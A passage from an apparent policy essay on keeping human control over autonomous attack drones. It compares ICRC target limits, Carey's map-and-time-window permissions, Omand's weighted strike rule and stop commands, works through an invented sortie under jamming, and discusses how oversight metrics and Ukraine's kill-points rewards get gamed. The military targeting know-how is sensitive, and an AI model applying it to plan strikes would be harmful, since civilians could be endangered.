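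The ICRC's limit on target type would end most self-targeted hunting on supply roads. A van is a military target only while soldiers are using it, and the ICRC warns that a weapon set to attack utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Armour is a safer target, but Watling's count of Russian tanks near the front showed that it is rare. Guns and air defence systems would still qualify, but a commander might lose most of the drones without hitting anything. The limit on target type is therefore the expensive one, and it makes these limits likely to fail the test of cost.

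### Carey's map and time windows

Carey's scheme also limits where and when a weapon may choose its targets, but the limits vary from one piece of ground to the next. In the Lieber Institute post, it works like this:

1. Testers certify each type of weapon for particular programs. A program sets the types of target, the rules for attacking them and the degree of autonomy.
2. The commander divides the battlefield into cells and grades each one by its risk to civilians and friendly troops.
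3. Each cell gets a ceiling on autonomy, which depends on the weapon's rating, and a time window.
4. The crew loads the map before launch. The drone then changes program whenever it crosses a line or reaches a set time, without needing a message.
5. When a window expires or the drone crosses a boundary, it drops to its strictest mode until someone loads a new permission.

An Aegis captain can choose one program for the whole ship, but Carey points out that a single drone sortie may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground. A program strict enough for the village would remove most of the benefit of autonomy when the drone is over empty ground.

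Armies already control fire by place and time, using no-fire areas and "kill boxes", where forces may attack more freely for a set period. Carey would add a limit on autonomy to these measures. Each boundary would have a rating, a start time, an expiry time and a record of who set it. After a wrong strike, an investigator could then ask whether the commander graded the area correctly and whether the weapon's own rating was justified.

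### One sortie under Carey's scheme

Carey gives no worked example, so this one uses invented numbers. A crew launches a drone at 14:00. It flies at 25 metres a second and, until 14:30, may attack armoured vehicles in one cell of empty enemy ground without approval.

Jamming cuts the drone's link and satellite navigation six kilometres out. From then on, its estimated position drifts, again by 2 per cent of the distance flown. The nearest house is 200 metres outside the enemy cell, so the staff have set the cell's tolerance at 200 metres.

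| Time | Distance flown | Ground below | Strikes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | 0–3 km | Own rear area | None |
| 14:02:00 | 3–5 km | Village | None |
| 14:03:20 | 5–6 km | Open ground | Only with the pilot's approval |
| 14:04:00 | 6–8 km | Open ground, under jamming | None, because the pilot can't approve one |
| 14:05:20 | 8–9 km | Friendly position | None |
| 14:06:00 | 9–12 km | Contested ground | None, because the pilot can't approve one |
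| 14:08:00 | 12–16 km | Empty enemy ground | Armoured vehicles, without approval |
| 14:10:40 | Beyond 16 km | Empty enemy ground, error above 200 m | None |

The drone starts searching at 14:08, when its position could be wrong by 120 metres. By 14:10:40 it has flown 10 kilometres without satellite navigation and the possible error has grown to 200 metres, so a drone that seems to be at the edge of the cell could be over the house. Its permission must then drop to the strictest mode, although it is probably still inside the cell and the window has 19 minutes left. Nobody can send it a new permission through the jamming, so the drone has to disable itself.

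That leaves 160 seconds to search. The drone also shouldn't start an attack that would end after its permission expires. If the final approach takes 20 seconds, it has to lock on within the first 140 of those seconds.

If the drone launched later, the time limit would end the search before drift did. A drone launched at 14:21 would reach the cell at 14:29 and have only one minute to search.

Better navigation lets the drone search for much longer. If its position error grew by 1 per cent of the distance flown, the drone could fly 20 kilometres before the error reached 200 metres. That would give it 560 seconds to search, three and a half times as long. A camera that corrected the drone's position by matching the ground to a stored map could extend this further.

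Carey ties permission to the drone's position, but the harm depends on where the target is. In the example, a drone near the edge of the cell could recognise a vehicle a kilometre outside it. The same limits should therefore apply to the target's estimated position, though the estimate adds another source of error.

### Omand's weights

David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposes that commanders set values instead of boundaries. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, he lists the questions a person has to answer before a strike, including whether the target is legitimate, how reliable the intelligence is, how many civilians might die, and whether the attack can wait. The commander would weight each consideration, the weapon would apply the weights, and a log would record them. If the weapon got it wrong, the commander who set the weights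 would be accountable.

Omand gives no formula, but a very simple version would allow an attack only if

confidence × military value > weight on civilian life × expected civilian deaths

Suppose a tank is worth 100 points, and the software estimates a 90 per cent chance that it has found one and an average of 0.05 civilian deaths from an attack. If the commander values a civilian life at 1,000 points, the expected military gain is 90 points and the expected civilian harm is 50, so the drone attacks. At 2,000 points per life, the expected harm is 100, so it doesn't. The log would record the value the commander chose, which Omand says is easier to examine than a decision someone made in three seconds under fire.

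The weights need no link and take very little attention. They fail if the software's estimates are bad. If it hasn't detected a family beside the tank, it will predict almost no deaths, and even a very high weight won't stop the strike. A commander under pressure can also halve the weight in a moment, which changes the behaviour of every drone that uses it.

Some of Omand's questions should be fixed conditions rather than weights. Whether the target is military has to be one, because the law forbids attacking a civilian object however much military value the attack would have. The ICRC adds that judging whether a target is military depends on context and can't be reduced entirely to a formula.

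In 2014 Omand chaired a commission that concluded autonomous weapons couldn't be programmed to follow the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. Omand has since changed his mind because of recent AI, though he still thinks a crowded city is a much harder setting than the sea. The proposal is therefore more convincing for a ship facing a swarm than for a drone above a road.

### Supervision with a stop command

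Supervised autonomy suits air defence better than attack drones, because a stop command can't reach a jammed drone and a person watching several drones may notice a mistake too late.

Engineers can reverse the command so that the drone attacks only while it keeps receiving a signal that permits it to. This is safer, but it lets the enemy disarm every drone by jamming the signal. Carey's time windows have a similar effect but rely on a clock, which the enemy can't jam.

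### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Works without a link? | Fits the time? | Fits the attention? | Will a pressed commander keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval over a protected link | No, but jamming can't cut a fibre | Yes, except in mass attacks | One decision per strike | While fibre is affordable |
| Person chooses, software finishes | Yes, after lock-on | Yes, if the pilot sees the target early enough | One decision per strike | Yes, it saves money |
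| ICRC limits | Yes | Yes, set before launch | One decision per launch | Doubtful, because it excludes most targets |
| Carey's map | Yes, until drift or the clock ends permission | Yes, if the map is recent | One decision per cell and window | Yes, but with larger cells |
| Omand's weights | Yes | Yes, set before launch | One decision for many strikes | Yes, but with lower weights |
| Stop command | No | Only if the person reacts in time | Constant watching | Yes, in air defence |

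No arrangement does well on every test, so a force should use the strictest one that the situation allows. Near the front, that means a protected link or a target the pilot has chosen. For air defence, supervision with a stop command fits. Maps make more sense as a last resort, for places where no link works and no civilians live, and with the ICRC's limits on target type. Carey instead wants them to replace per-strike approval as the main safeguard.

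### Objections to judging an area

Carey's scheme depends on an accurate map, and maps become outdated. Suppose a reconnaissance drone saw no civilians in the enemy cell at 13:50, and the attack drone arrives at 14:08. If civilians enter the cell once every ten hours on average, there is a 3 per cent chance that someone has arrived in those 18 minutes. If they enter once an hour, the chance is 26 per cent. The window should therefore depend on when someone last checked the cell, and busy cells need windows of only a few minutes.

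Carey agrees that keeping the map correct is "the real work", but says military staffs already collect the information it needs. He also expects software to become better than people at grading cells, and would let it draft the map as long as people make the decisions. Letting software draft the map risks bringing back the problem the scheme is meant to solve, because an officer who approves 500 drafted cells a day may check them no better than an analyst checks targets. Carey answers that commanders can make cells large enough for a person to review each one, though a larger cell is more likely to contain a farmhouse.

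Commanders will also want to enlarge cells to hit more targets, which is a worse reason. Doubling a cell's length, width and time window gives a drone four times the area and twice the time in which to encounter a civilian, or eight times the exposure overall. For any cell above a set size, a force could require a second signature from someone whose career doesn't depend on the number of strikes. This will slow commanders down in a crisis, and some will ask for an exemption.

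Certification is vulnerable too, because the company selling a weapon and the army that needs it both want a high rating. Carey accepts that ratings guarantee nothing. Showing that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 strikes takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The ICRC says a weapon needs a new legal review whenever a software change affects how it selects targets. If the maker released such a change every month, testers would have to run thousands of trials a month or certify versions they had barely tested. Independent testers with secret test sites would help only if they could also withdraw a rating in wartime.

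The hardest objection is legal. The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, so the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the cell and at any time in the window. Since 2021 the ICRC has said that limits on area and time should allow human judgement "in relation to a specific attack".

In the ICRC's view, attackers have a continuing duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so advance instructions aren't enough on their own. An automatic switch-off doesn't fully meet that duty either. If a force could feasibly use a weapon that lets a person intervene, the law may require it to do so. On this reading, a commander with fibre-optic drones in range might not be allowed to send a self-targeting drone just because it is cheaper.

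Carey replies that the law's main tests already depend largely on the place, such as where civilians are and what a strike there would risk. States disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons. The two views nearly agree about a small cell that someone checked minutes ago and where the drone may attack only tanks, because a commander can foresee nearly every strike it could make. They differ more as the cell grows, the window lengthens or the list of targets expands to include vans.

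### Signs that control is failing

An oversight arrangement can stay in the rulebook long after it has stopped working. A force can watch for five signs of this, but people will learn to game any measure that affects their careers, so each sign needs a second check.

| Sign | How to measure it | How people can game it | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total approval | Share of proposed targets approved, by reviewer and workload | Refuse a few obviously bad targets | Plant known mistakes |
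| Falling review times | Typical time from opening a target to deciding | Leave the target open while doing something else | See whether reviewers still catch planted mistakes |
| Growing cells and windows | Square kilometres × hours permitted each week | Split large cells and renew short windows automatically | Add up every cell and renewal |
| Strikes with no named author | Share of weapons used that match a signed order | Put one officer's name on everything | Count orders per officer per hour |
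| Losses nobody investigates | Share of lost weapons and reported civilian deaths with a finished inquiry | Blame jamming and close the file | Have outsiders reopen a random sample |

The Cipher Brief article recommends regularly checking how often people overrule or change the software's output, and treating approval rates near 100 per cent under a heavy workload as a warning. It also recommends capping the number of urgent alerts each person receives.

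A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are failing, because the software may be good. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 90 per cent of its targets. A reviewer who approves 99 per cent catches at most one in ten of its mistakes. But nobody knows the software's error rate during a battle, so it is useful to plant known mistakes among the targets and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 45 out of 50, they are probably paying attention. The planted mistakes should come from real past errors, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes.

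A compulsory review period makes the timing measure less useful. If nobody can approve a target in under two minutes, every recorded review will last at least two minutes, whether or not anyone read the evidence.

The size of cells is easier to check. One cell of four square kilometres open for two hours gives eight square-kilometre-hours of permission, and so do 16 cells of one square kilometre open for half an hour. Drones have the same total freedom in both cases, although the average cell looks much stricter in the second. A rising total may still be justified if the army is advancing into empty country, so auditors should compare it with the number of civilians nearby.

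Küsters and Conradie use the phrase "human beyond the loop" for systems that choose targets and whose actions nobody can reconstruct afterwards. They suggest banning these systems and requiring tamper-proof targeting logs. An attack drone usually destroys its own log when it explodes, so the crew would have to keep a copy of the map, program and permissions they loaded onto it. That copy would show what the drone was allowed to do but would not record its actions.

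They also want EU states to report targeting errors involving AI to a shared database, modeled on aviation safety reporting. Armies have a reason to hide such errors. Anonymous reporting might reduce that problem, but it would make it harder to hold a particular commander responsible.

### Rewards for confirmed kills

Control can also fail because an army rewards its units for strikes. In *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, Laichter (2026) describes how Ukrainian units submit videos of their strikes and earn points for verified results. They spend the points on drones and other equipment in a government-run online marketplace, where units placed $1 billion of orders in its first year. The defence ministry also publishes rankings of units by points.

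The rewards are meant to change how units behave. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence quotes Fedorov, then the minister, on the units: "the more targets they destroy, the more points they earn". According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, analysts in Kyiv check thousands of hits a day. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. One soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and deliberately attacked already disabled vehicles.

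In *Gamified War in Ukraine*, Al-Majdalani (2026) connects such behaviour with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a goal. Units may choose targets that earn more points over ones that matter more to the battle.

The scheme may also help human control. *Ready Soldier One* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by two US Army lawyers, argues that compulsory video encourages lawful strikes because investigators can examine the recording. The video requirement also gives crews a reason to keep a working link, since a drone without one can't send back proof, although a second drone can film the result. But the lawyers concede that units might not be required to submit doubtful strikes, and that some may attack on incomplete intelligence to earn points.

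The strength of that temptation depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a pilot earns one point for killing a soldier and nothing for killing a civilian. A pilot who is only 70 per cent sure that a figure is a soldier can expect to gain 0.7 points by attacking. If the pilot lost ten points for killing a civilian, they could expect to gain only when more than about 91 per cent sure. The penalty works only if someone discovers the mistake, so auditors need recordings of whole flights, including strikes that units never submitted for points.

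Points can also encourage restraint. An analyst told the BBC that capturing a soldier earned ten times as many points as killing one. Attempting a capture instead of taking a certain kill therefore earns more points on average whenever the chance of success is above 10 per cent. Even so, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a video submitted for points in which a soldier throws his hands above his head and begins to run. A second video shows his body. He might have been surrendering or afraid, and a reviewer who counts only hits has no reason to find out which.

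Some lawyers question the rewards themselves. The Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* examines whether Russian and Ukrainian rewards for killing soldiers violate the prohibition on "outlawry", an old and poorly defined rule related to putting a price on an enemy's head.

Ukraine's newest reward, introduced in December 2026, gives short-range air defence units five times the usual points for shooting down a jet-powered drone. The bonus makes sense while so many of these drones get through, but it gives crews an extra reason to fire quickly at anything fast, including Ukraine's own F-16s.

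Al-Majdalani argues that changes to the points Ukraine awards for strikes should be debated as strategic decisions. Ukraine doubled the points for striking Russian personnel in September 2025, and in April 2026 it made killing a drone operator worth twice as much as killing an infantryman. To test how such rewards affect human judgement, auditors could take random samples of full flight recordings from the months before and after each change and compare how often crews attacked people they hadn't clearly identified.
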